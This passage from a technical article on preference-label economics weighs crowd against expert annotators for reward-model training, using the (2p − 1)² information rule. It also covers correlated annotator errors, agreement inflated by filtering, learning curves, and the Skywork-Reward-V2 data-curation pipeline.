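Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested this trade-off with simulated annotators. They took 12 datasets with known yes-or-no answers, hid the answers and generated new labels with a chosen accuracy. They then trained decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple tests, and measured their accuracy on held-out examples. In one experiment, a new example cost three times as much as a label, and each label was right 60% of the time. Buying five labels per example and taking the majority beat single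 labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The (2p − 1)² rule also favors five labels, which at those prices give about two thirds more information per dollar than single labels.

When new examples were free, the results were mixed. On a dataset of mushrooms, labels with 80% accuracy improved decision trees more when they went to new examples than when they went to the 50 examples the trees already had. With 60% accuracy and 100 starting examples, however, relabeling those examples worked better. The formula would have favored new examples both times. Decision trees can fit individual wrong labels more closely than a logistic regression with few features can, which may explain the difference. Large reward models can also memorize wrong labels, which is a reason not to rely on the formula alone.

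Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make a stronger case for single labels. They assumed that examples were free and the number of labels was fixed, and proved that for two-way classification, one label per example is best once workers are at least 82.5% accurate. In their experiments, it was also best at much lower accuracies, provided the training method estimated each worker's reliability. One experiment used 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and 100 simulated workers, of whom only about a fifth knew the answers and the rest guessed at random. Their method still did best with one label on as many images as possible. A standard method improved with up to five labels per image, because it relied on repeated labels to identify which workers were guessing.

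They found the same with real workers' labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had marked 80 kinds of object. With a budget of 35,000 sets of labels, one worker per photograph was again best. When they used all of the roughly nine workers per photograph, their method scored 0.451 on a combined measure of missed and falsely reported objects, compared with 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for training on the official answers, so most of the loss from noisy labels remained.

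The two studies are consistent. Repeated labels are good value when a comparison costs much more than a label, as with $0.60 crowd labels on $5 comparisons. When expert labels cost $15, the comparison costs less than the label, so it is usually better to put the next $15 toward labeling a new comparison.

A developer who buys several labels per item should avoid reducing them to a majority vote. A five-to-four vote and a nine-to-nothing vote give the same result, although the first suggests a closer comparison. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) analyses a logistic model and finds that training on majority votes gives a less precise estimate than training on all the labels, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labels per item. In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, keeping the split as weighted copies of the example did at least as well as majority voting when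 labels were 60% accurate, but had no advantage when they were 80% accurate.

### Giving better annotators more weight

Majority voting also gives every annotator's vote the same weight. If each annotator's accuracy is known and their errors are independent, the best way to settle a yes-or-no question is a weighted vote, a classical result that *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) restates. The vote of an annotator with accuracy p has weight log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for an expert at 0.9, 0.85 for a crowdworker at 0.7, and zero for someone who guesses. With these weights, it takes three agreeing crowdworkers to outvote the expert.

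In practice nobody knows the accuracies in advance. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them and the correct answers together. The procedure starts by treating the majority vote on each item as the truth. It uses those provisional answers to estimate how often each annotator gives each label for each true answer. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to annotators it estimates to be more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because it keeps separate error rates for each true answer, it can also correct for an annotator who leans toward one label, such as "A is better".

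The possible gain from identifying the better annotators depends on how much annotators differ in accuracy. Suppose half a crowd is right 90% of the time and the other half guesses. Its average accuracy is 0.7, but its average value of (2p − 1)², where p is an annotator's accuracy, is 0.32, twice that of a crowd in which everyone is at 0.7. A developer who can tell the two halves apart gets twice as much information from the same number of labels. Standard reward model training weights every label equally, so it gains nothing from the difference. Karger and colleagues assumed that workers come and go anonymously. A developer with a stable workforce can also use past results to choose whom to ask next.

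Snow and colleagues tried a version of voting that checks each worker's labels against expert labels for some items. Compared with plain voting, it raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.4 points on ordering events.

The original procedure fails if each item has only one label, because the majority vote is then that label and every annotator appears to be perfect. Khetan and colleagues solved this by training a model on the raw labels and comparing each worker's labels with the model's predictions. If each worker labels enough examples, those who guess will disagree with the model more often than those who are careful. Cai and Li instead show users one answer from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model. A user who picks the stronger model's answer much less often than expected is probably not paying attention.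 The developer has to know how often attentive users prefer the stronger model, because a user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive when the difference in quality is small, or mostly careless when it is large.

### Errors that annotators share

All the calculations so far assume that one crowdworker's mistake makes another's no more likely. This is doubtful for preference labels, because annotators see the same two answers and may fall for the same confident tone. If the correlation between any two annotators' errors is ρ, then k votes vary as much as a smaller number of independent votes would:

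Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

As the number of votes k grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation ρ of 0.1, ten votes are worth 5.3 independent ones and a thousand are worth slightly less than ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for information sources in general and called them remarkably low.

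*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for the accuracy of a correlated majority:

P(majority correct) ≈ Φ((p − 1/2) / √(p(1 − p) / effective votes))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For nine crowdworkers at 0.7 with a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 3.5 effective votes and an accuracy of about 0.79, compared with 0.90 for independent voters. At $5 per comparison, matching the information in one expert label costs about $19.60 with these voters, compared with $10.34 with independent voters and $20 for the expert label itself. Stopping at five votes would lower the cost to about $18. A moderate correlation removes nearly all of the crowd's advantage from redundancy.

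*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides some evidence on how large ρ is among people. It used datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, mostly for whether one sentence follows from another. Samples of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The true correlation could be higher, because the reference answer was the majority view of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. The tasks also weren't preference comparisons.

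Language models tend to make the same errors. Kohli found that nine models from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid-Skene weighting, which estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. On one dataset it did worse than plain voting. The method overestimates the reliability of annotators who repeat one another's mistakes, because it counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

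More accurate labelers can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested model judges on preference pairs. They made ten judges by running five small models with two prompt styles each. These judges were right 63% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.2. Three much stronger models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Human experts who learned from the same textbooks may share errors too, in which case a second expert label on the same comparison would add less than the first.

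### Comparisons that most of the crowd gets wrong

Extra votes make the majority label less accurate when most annotators favor the wrong answer. On the question about Schrödinger's cat, people who have never studied physics may well prefer the longer, wrong answer. If 40% of them choose correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%.

The (2p − 1)² rule doesn't show whether labels are usually right or usually wrong. It assigns the same value to an accuracy of 0.4 as to 0.6, because someone who knew that the labels were usually wrong could reverse them and be right 60% of the time. A developer who doesn't know they are usually wrong will train the reward model on them unchanged. If the crowd reliably prefers longer answers, spreading the labels over more comparisons doesn't help, since the reward model then learns the preference for length more precisely.

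An average can hide such comparisons. A crowd that is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the comparisons and 40% of the time on the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.7, the same as in the table, but nine votes raise it to only 0.80 instead of 0.90. Beyond about eleven votes, accuracy falls toward 0.75, because the majority becomes certain to be wrong on the remaining quarter. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, with enough voters, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared causes push each voter's accuracy below one half. If there are no such cases, correlation only slows the majority's convergence on the correct answer.

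The correlation between two workers' errors in this example is only 0.14, so by the formula for effective votes, the crowd would be worth at most seven independent votes. A majority of seven independent voters, each right 70% of the time, would be right 87% of the time, but this crowd can't reach that accuracy at any size. Hossain and colleagues caution about their own figures that the number of effective votes describes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

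No analysis of the crowd's labels alone can reliably find these comparisons. If nine crowdworkers and one physicist label the cat question and eight of the crowdworkers are wrong, Dawid-Skene weighting counts the physicist's disagreement with the majority as evidence against the physicist. Comparisons with trusted verdicts can reveal the problem, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of them for this purpose. In a technical subject, those verdicts usually have to come from specialists, so even a developer who plans to buy only crowd labels needs to pay for some expert ones.

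## How reliable specialist and crowd labels prove on the same comparisons

Whether a specialist's label is worth its price depends on how accurate specialists and crowd workers each are. Most preference comparisons have no reference answer to check labels against, but researchers can still measure how often annotators agree. When both groups have labelled the same comparisons, the results differ by subject. Crowd votes look about as reliable as experts' votes on computer code. On literary prose, a trained reader's label carries roughly five times as much information as a general reader's, but the two groups prefer different texts.

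### From agreement to accuracy

Two annotators who make random, independent mistakes agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy p, then

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it: the value is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. With two equally common verdicts, chance produces 50% agreement, so

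kappa = (P(agree) − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2p − 1)²

The break-even rule compares this quantity between pools, so the break-even price ratio is the experts' kappa divided by the crowd's. If experts have a kappa of 0.6 and crowdworkers 0.2, an expert label is worth three times the price of a crowd label. This shortcut is unreliable when annotators make the same mistakes, which raises kappa without making anyone more accurate, or when the two pools judge by different criteria.

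### Two crowdworkers and two experts on MultiPref

The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts held a graduate degree in the relevant subject. In August 2026, the independent researcher Anik Jha published an analysis of the two groups in *Whose Gold?*.

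The two experts chose different labels (A, B or a tie) on 50.1% of the comparisons, although MultiPref had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary. Crowdworkers weren't obviously worse, since they agreed with each other on about 55% of the comparisons where the experts agreed with each other.

That left 2,885 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. The two pools chose different labels on 23.6% of them. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner.

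Jha relied on this subset because a pool of two has no majority when its members split. Someone has to choose a rule for those cases, and the choice changes the result enormously:

| Rule when two annotators split | Different label | Opposite winner | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
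| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Use only unanimous comparisons | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Under the first rule, if one expert picks A and the other B, the experts' label becomes A. If both crowdworkers picked B, the pools appear to contradict each other, although one expert sided with the crowd. Calling every split a tie has the opposite effect. The 2.5% in that row counts the same 265 or so comparisons as the 9.2%, but as a share of the whole dataset. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because comparisons on which each pool is unanimous are probably easier than the rest.

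These figures don't show which pool was right, because MultiPref has no reference verdicts, or even that the pools differ in skill. If all four annotators came from one pool, made independent mistakes and were each right 82% of the time, then, ignoring ties, the two pairs would still name opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where each pair agreed internally. Two groups can also disagree when neither is a crowd. In Jha's second dataset, which has 246 comparisons from the benchmark MT-Bench, the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts chose different labels 30.5% of the time and opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

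Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either pool's labels. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the pool would move at least one model in a ranking of ten. A reward model also learns from individual labels, not from a ranking, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the two pools' labels would produce the same reward model, and Jha didn't test this by training one.

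Jha also had three open-weight language models judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons, showing each one in both orders. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict both times, all three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over the full sample, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points. Jha suggests that the models may have picked up crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but couldn't test this. A developer who checks a model judge against crowd labels will therefore probably find slightly higher agreement than one who checks it against expert labels, though that doesn't mean the crowd is right.

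### Both pools on code, fiction and medicine

Visitors to the platform behind *BigCodeArena* (2025) compare programs written by two language models and vote for the better one. Two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, ran the code again for 470 of these comparisons and voted without knowing the original result. One expert agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

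Three agreement rates are enough to estimate three accuracies if mistakes are independent, because any two annotators then satisfy

2 × P(agree) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Solving for all three gives about 87% and 94% for the experts and 91% for the original voters. On these estimates the break-even price ratio is almost exactly 1, so a developer who paid any premium for the experts would lose money. But people who visit a website to compare code can probably program, and a general pool of crowdworkers might do much worse.

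Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a much larger gap. They showed pairs of short literary passages, one by a human writer and one by a language model, to 28 readers from creative writing programs and 516 college graduates recruited on Prolific. On 150 pairs where the model was an ordinary prompted one, the trained readers agreed on which passage was better written with a kappa of 0.41, 5.1 times the general readers' 0.08.

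The trained readers earned $7.50 per comparison, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Two 450-word passages take nearly four minutes to read, and readers also had to write a few sentences of explanation. If each comparison took six minutes, a general reader's label cost $1.50 and a trained reader's cost five times as much, which is almost exactly the break-even ratio.

That calculation holds only if both groups have the same preferences, but the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers leaned toward the model's. Buying more labels from general readers would only make a developer more certain of a preference the trained readers don't share. Which preference is right depends on the model's intended readers, and Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the general readers are closer to the book-buying public.

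The disagreement nearly disappeared when the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which uses the same design, reports that the gap between the groups' majority preferences on writing quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, probably because the new passages no longer contained the clichés that experts had marked down. Experts can therefore be worth paying for with one generation of models and much less so with the next, because they no longer notice anything the crowd misses.

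The evidence from medicine is thinner. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers to patients' questions one at a time. The laypeople rated every model favorably and barely distinguished between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand. But the laypeople judged qualities such as clarity and trust, so the study didn't directly test whether they could spot a medical error.

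### How often specialists agree with one another

The earlier examples assumed a specialist who is right 90% of the time. Two such specialists would agree on 82% of two-way comparisons, but many real specialists agree less often.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts, mostly computer scientists with doctorates, an average of $31 an hour to rank long research reports. Each set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes and produced three pairwise labels, at about $8 each. Two experts gave the same label 55.0% of the time, with a tie against a win counted as a disagreement. The researchers say agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so they must have counted more generously. Agreement was also higher on comparisons limited to three systems of clearly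 different quality. The experts weighed criteria differently, with one caring most about relevance and coverage and another about whether the citations supported the claims.

In *DesignPref* (2025), designers compared two versions of an app screen. They agreed on the winner 72% of the time for forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time for login screens and media players. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experts sorted automated code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreed with each other 48% to 75% of the time.

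Three annotators with legal training did somewhat better in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They compared the reasoning in 500 pairs of answers and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. The study also reports that at least two of the three agreed on 96.0% of the questions, but with three possible labels, random choices would produce such agreement on about 78% of them.

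Reliability depends heavily on difficulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had experts and crowdworkers classify the same 20 political science texts. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, and 60% where the models disagreed. Assuming two categories and independent errors, this corresponds to a fall in expert accuracy from 96% to 72%, and a fall of more than three quarters in the information per label. Crowdworkers agreed with each other less than the experts did, so the specialists had an advantage, but on difficult texts they lost much of the reliability a buyer expects from them.

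On some comparisons, neither specialists nor crowd workers have an advantage. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, had five Prolific workers judge each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven criteria, at $0.06 per judgment. On about a fifth of the pairs, the workers failed to reach a majority on most criteria. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of those pairs and reached an average alpha of 0.03, practically no better than chance. They chose the neutral option more often than the crowd did, which suggests the answers were too similar to separate.

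### Agreement after the outliers are gone

Published agreement figures often describe only the labels left after the developer has discarded those that disagreed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how this raises agreement without making annotators more accurate. The raw kappa was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the same filtering as for HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps the three most similar labels and drops the most disputed comparisons. Leaving out comparisons whose average was a tie raised it to 0.878.

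If five people each flip a coin to choose A or B, at least three will always match. Keeping only three matching choices gives perfect agreement, but the result is right only half the time. Selecting labels this way inflates agreement less when there are more than two grades, but it still inflates the kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference.

Other filters work in the same way. Gienapp and colleagues raised their crowd's alpha from 0.19 to 0.41 by removing roughly the least competent quarter of workers, and to 0.48 by also excluding pairs that were too similar. They estimated competence largely from agreement with other workers, so some of the increase was inevitable. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), nine assessors rated email subject lines for an online counseling service. They agreed too little for their ratings to be usable until the researchers dropped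 116 of the 253 subject lines.

Filtering can still produce better training data, since it removes comparisons that nobody could settle. But using the filtered figure in the break-even rule as if it described one purchased label is a mistake, because the developer also paid for the discarded labels. A fair comparison between pools uses raw agreement on the same comparisons, or applies the same filter to both and includes the discarded labels in each pool's cost.

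### Better procedure with the same people

Agreement can also rise because annotators understand the task better. Clearer instructions from Yasunaga and colleagues raised unanimity among three annotators on correctness from 61% to 75%. When annotators chose the better of two answers, the instructions also raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

For yes-or-no verdicts with independent mistakes, the chance that three annotators all agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), where p is each annotator's accuracy. The improvement in agreement on correctness therefore implies that accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%, which gives 39% more information per label. A pilot of 200 judgments would pay for itself after a little over 500 further labels, whatever the price per label, not counting the developer's time. In the earlier example, switching to specialists brought four times the information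 at 25 times the price, so clearer instructions are the obvious thing to try first. Some of the gain may be illusory, however, because the new instructions also told annotators to ignore the ambiguous details they had been disagreeing about.

Choosing better annotators within a pool can also help. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of annotators for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from the same series, at 0.479 to 0.699, with an average of 0.617. If these figures are read as accuracies, the best annotator's labels carried nearly three times as much information as an average annotator's.

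Discussion between annotators costs more, but agreement was higher with it in one study. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank edited images, either alone or in pairs that talked until they agreed. On whether an edit had left the rest of the image intact, the strict agreement rate was 82.88% among experts working alone and 95.00% among pairs. For overall quality, the rates were 79.06% and 90.32%. Agreement was measured between separate pairs, so the higher rates don't merely reflect two people settling their differences.

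Each verdict required two experts, though, and usually more time. The labor per verdict at least doubled, while the information per verdict rose by less than 40%, even if we assume the rates describe agreement between just two verdicts, which is the interpretation most favorable to discussion. As with repeated votes, the extra labor is easier to justify for a test set than for training data.

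## What a reward model gains from more labels and from cleaner ones

A developer can improve a reward model by buying more labels or more accurate ones. As long as annotators' mistakes are random, either purchase can replace the other, because noisy labels act like a smaller set of clean ones. The two are no longer interchangeable when annotators share a bias or when the comparisons leave out important prompts.

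### How quickly the curve flattens

Shen and colleagues measured how much a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons improves with each doubling of its training data, using four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. The gain was largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. For comparisons of summaries, they cite an older estimate of 1.1% per doubling, up to 65,000 comparisons. Larger models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

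Even if each doubling of the number of comparisons brings the same gain, costs rise steeply. If going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons adds 2%, the next 2% takes another 20,000, and the 2% after that takes another 40,000. The remaining mistakes also tend to be on answers of nearly equal quality, where a slightly better estimate of the reward changes few rankings.

Errors in the test labels also limit measured accuracy. In HH-RLHF, the dataset on which Wu reversed labels, researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of comparisons. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 75% of the time, so a perfect reward model would score only about 75% on such labels. A developer whose accuracy curve levels off near that figure needs a cleaner test set before deciding whether to buy more training data.

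The gain in the language model's answers flattens as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on it:

Gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and q is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. K limits how far optimization can move the language model from its original behavior. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2qM suit that prompt. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so even a perfect choice among the suitable answers improves very slowly as M grows.

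To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the annotators. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and scored the picks with the large model. A curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. On the fitted curve, doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much to the gain as doubling from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels.

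The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The large model's labels are also probably more consistent than people's.

### Random mistakes shift the curve sideways

By the (2p − 1)² rule, n labels with accuracy p carry as much information as n × (2p − 1)² perfect ones. On a chart where each step to the right doubles the number of labels, the whole curve shifts right by 0.6 steps for labels with 90% accuracy and 2.6 steps for labels with 70%. The curve still reaches the same height, but it takes more labels to get there. One expert label with 90% accuracy is therefore worth four crowd labels with 70% accuracy anywhere on the curve. The flattening of the curve affects whether another label is worth buying, but it doesn't change which pool to buy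 from.

Researchers have tested parts of this by adding known errors to real datasets. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Under the rule, this is equivalent to losing 2.6 doublings, which should reduce accuracy on SafeRLHF by roughly 6% to 12%. The four models trained on that dataset lost between 6% and 15%. The rule is less accurate for comparisons between datasets. Models gained less per doubling on HH-RLHF than on SafeRLHF, so they should also have lost less from the reversals, but they lost an average of 12% on HH-RLHF and 9% on SafeRLHF.

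Wu reversed labels at random to test how much mistakes shrink the lead that a reward model gives the better answer. In theory, the lead on close comparisons is multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the share of labels that are correct, so it should halve when 25% of the labels are wrong. For a true lead of two points, it should halve at 20%. The lead actually halved at 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The average of these results is about what the theory predicts, but the larger model tolerated twice as many errors, and the formula doesn't include model size.

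Graded labels tolerate some errors even better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns where annotators draw the line between grades such as "slightly better" and "better". Shifting every label by one grade left its average benchmark score between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. An expert who merely grades more strictly than a crowdworker therefore adds little. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no visible harm. Under the rule, such a dataset is equivalent to an uncorrupted one about 56% as large. This is a loss of less than one doubling, which would be hard to see on a benchmark.

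*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in simulations where the true reward is known, noisier, more ambiguous labels led to higher regret, which is the reward lost by following the learned model instead of the true one.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested quantity against quality more directly in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled comparisons, using a language model's internal activations as its input, and used it to label 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the original ones 57% to 62% of the time. By the rule, 50,000 such labels are equivalent to about 1,000 to 2,900 original ones, so they should be more useful than the 500 that the classifier learned from. Language models trained on the classifier's labels did consistently win against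 models trained directly on the 500.

Galatolo and Beloucif also report that, in most settings, the cheap labels stayed competitive with 50 to 100 times as many original labels as the classifier used. The flat curve may explain part of this. On another dataset, Nectar, the classifier was right 75% of the time, so its 50,000 labels should be worth 12,800, only two doublings short of the full set. The test is still rough, because a classifier's mistakes aren't random and a model judge decided which language model won.

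### Skywork-Reward-V2: 40 million comparisons, few of them checked by people

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest published experiment on cleaning preference data. Its annotators earned well under a dollar per comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of the comparisons. The team kept 26 million and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

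The team started from a seed set of 80,000 comparisons. For each one, language models wrote short notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge it. Annotators then checked the comparisons against these notes. They had to verify facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The team called human-verified labels "gold" and those from language models "silver".

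The first stage repeated one cycle eight times. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold comparison the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from public data whose labels it had not yet verified. It retrieved fewer when the model was correct but uncertain, and perhaps only one when the model was correct and confident. The team then had several language models relabel the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones in the prompt as examples, and pooled their verdicts. People also labelled more gold data in each cycle. Fewer than 500,000 comparisons went through full human verification, and the team's weekly output suggests the number was closer to 100,000.

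The second stage used no human labor. The team kept a comparison's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Language models labelled the rest, again guided by human-labelled examples. As a further filter, the team trained a second reward model only on gold labels. A comparison passed if its label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the first reward model. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, these figures were 71% and 60%.

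The best reward model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. Training with the new model also raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, whereas training with an older Skywork reward model lowered it to 31.6.

The team tested cleaning on an early version of the dataset with 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the seed brought almost no gain. About 290,000 curated comparisons, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best 70-billion-parameter one. That score comes from an early point in a long training run, and the 290,000 comparisons had already passed through filters that took the whole project to build, so a developer who collected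 only 290,000 comparisons couldn't count on the same result.

The first stage shows how much of the gain depended on people:

| Training data | Seed | After 1 cycle | After 8 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus the discarded comparisons with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

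The scores are benchmark averages. Without human guidance, adding the reversed comparisons made little difference (74.5 after eight cycles). With guidance, adding them raised the score by four points. Many of the discarded comparisons were therefore probably usable but mislabeled, and a developer that simply deletes suspect comparisons may be losing useful data it has already paid for.

In a separate test on a single cycle, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3. The gain from human annotation varied greatly with the information and tools available. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, they improved the reward model by 0.4 points. With the written notes they improved it by 1.1, and with the notes, search engines and language models by 3.2. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, but on three different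 samples of comparisons. Those samples had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

These results compare curated data with uncurated data, not specialists with a crowd, because the annotators were fewer than 20 trained generalists. They do suggest that tools can supply part of what a specialist would contribute. On objective questions, people without language-model tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, while language models guided by human labels and similar examples matched them 93% of the time. By the rule, a label from the second method carries nearly twice as much information. The comparison favors the second method, though, because the annotators who produced the gold labels had used such tools.

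Liu, Zeng and colleagues turn these results into a budget formula:

Total cost ≈ gold labels × price + silver labels × price + automatically filtered comparisons × price

A developer first chooses a target score and uses the learning curve to find how much curated data it requires. The developer then buys roughly 100,000 gold labels and spends the rest of the budget on the two cheaper kinds. The suggested stopping point is when another million comparisons adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points on the benchmark average.

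The formula has a single price for human labels, so it can't show whether some gold labels should come from specialists. The (2p − 1)² rule gives a rough answer. If a trained generalist is right 81% of the time and a specialist 90%, one specialist label is worth about 1.7 generalist labels. But a $15 specialist label costs 30 times as much as the $0.50 human label in the budgeting example. Specialists would be poor value for this project, although it favored objective, uncontroversial comparisons that an annotator could look up. The result would be different for comparisons where looking things up doesn't help.

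### Random mistakes, shared leanings and missing prompts

More labels reduce the harm from random mistakes but not the harm from a leaning that most annotators share. A simple formula shows the difference:

Squared error ≈ c / (n × (2p − 1)²) + b²

The error is the gap between the reward difference the model learns and the one the developer wants. The constant c depends on the model and the comparisons, n is the number of labels, and b is the bias the annotators share, such as giving extra credit for long answers. The first term falls toward zero as n grows, but the second stays the same. Once experts without that bias have brought their own error below b², no number of crowd labels can match them, so the break-even price ratio has no upper limit.

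Two experiments had almost the same share of wrong labels but very different results. In one test, Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them wrong, mostly on close comparisons. The gain still followed the same kind of curve, though the fit was slightly looser. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, all on the closest pairs, which nearly destroyed the signal. The Bradley-Terry formula always gives the better answer at least an even chance of winning, so its labels favor that answer on average, whereas Wu's labels for the closest pairs consistently favored the worse one.

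Random labeling mistakes can also make a reward model rely on superficial features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the labels carried no information about preferences, but the scores still partly followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Cleaner labels would reduce this reliance even if no annotator preferred long answers.

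Real errors fall somewhere between random and consistent, because their rate varies from one comparison to the next. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noise in public preference datasets whatever the source of the labels, and links it to complex or ambiguous prompts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, show what this does to training:

Expected loss = clean loss + average of [error rate × (loss on the wrong label − loss on the right label)]

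Where the error rate is high, the second part can outweigh the first, and the reward model learns the mistake.

If the error rate of each item were known, a developer could correct the loss. For errors that are equally likely in both directions, the corrected loss on an observed label is

(p × loss on that label − (1 − p) × loss on the opposite label) / (2p − 1)

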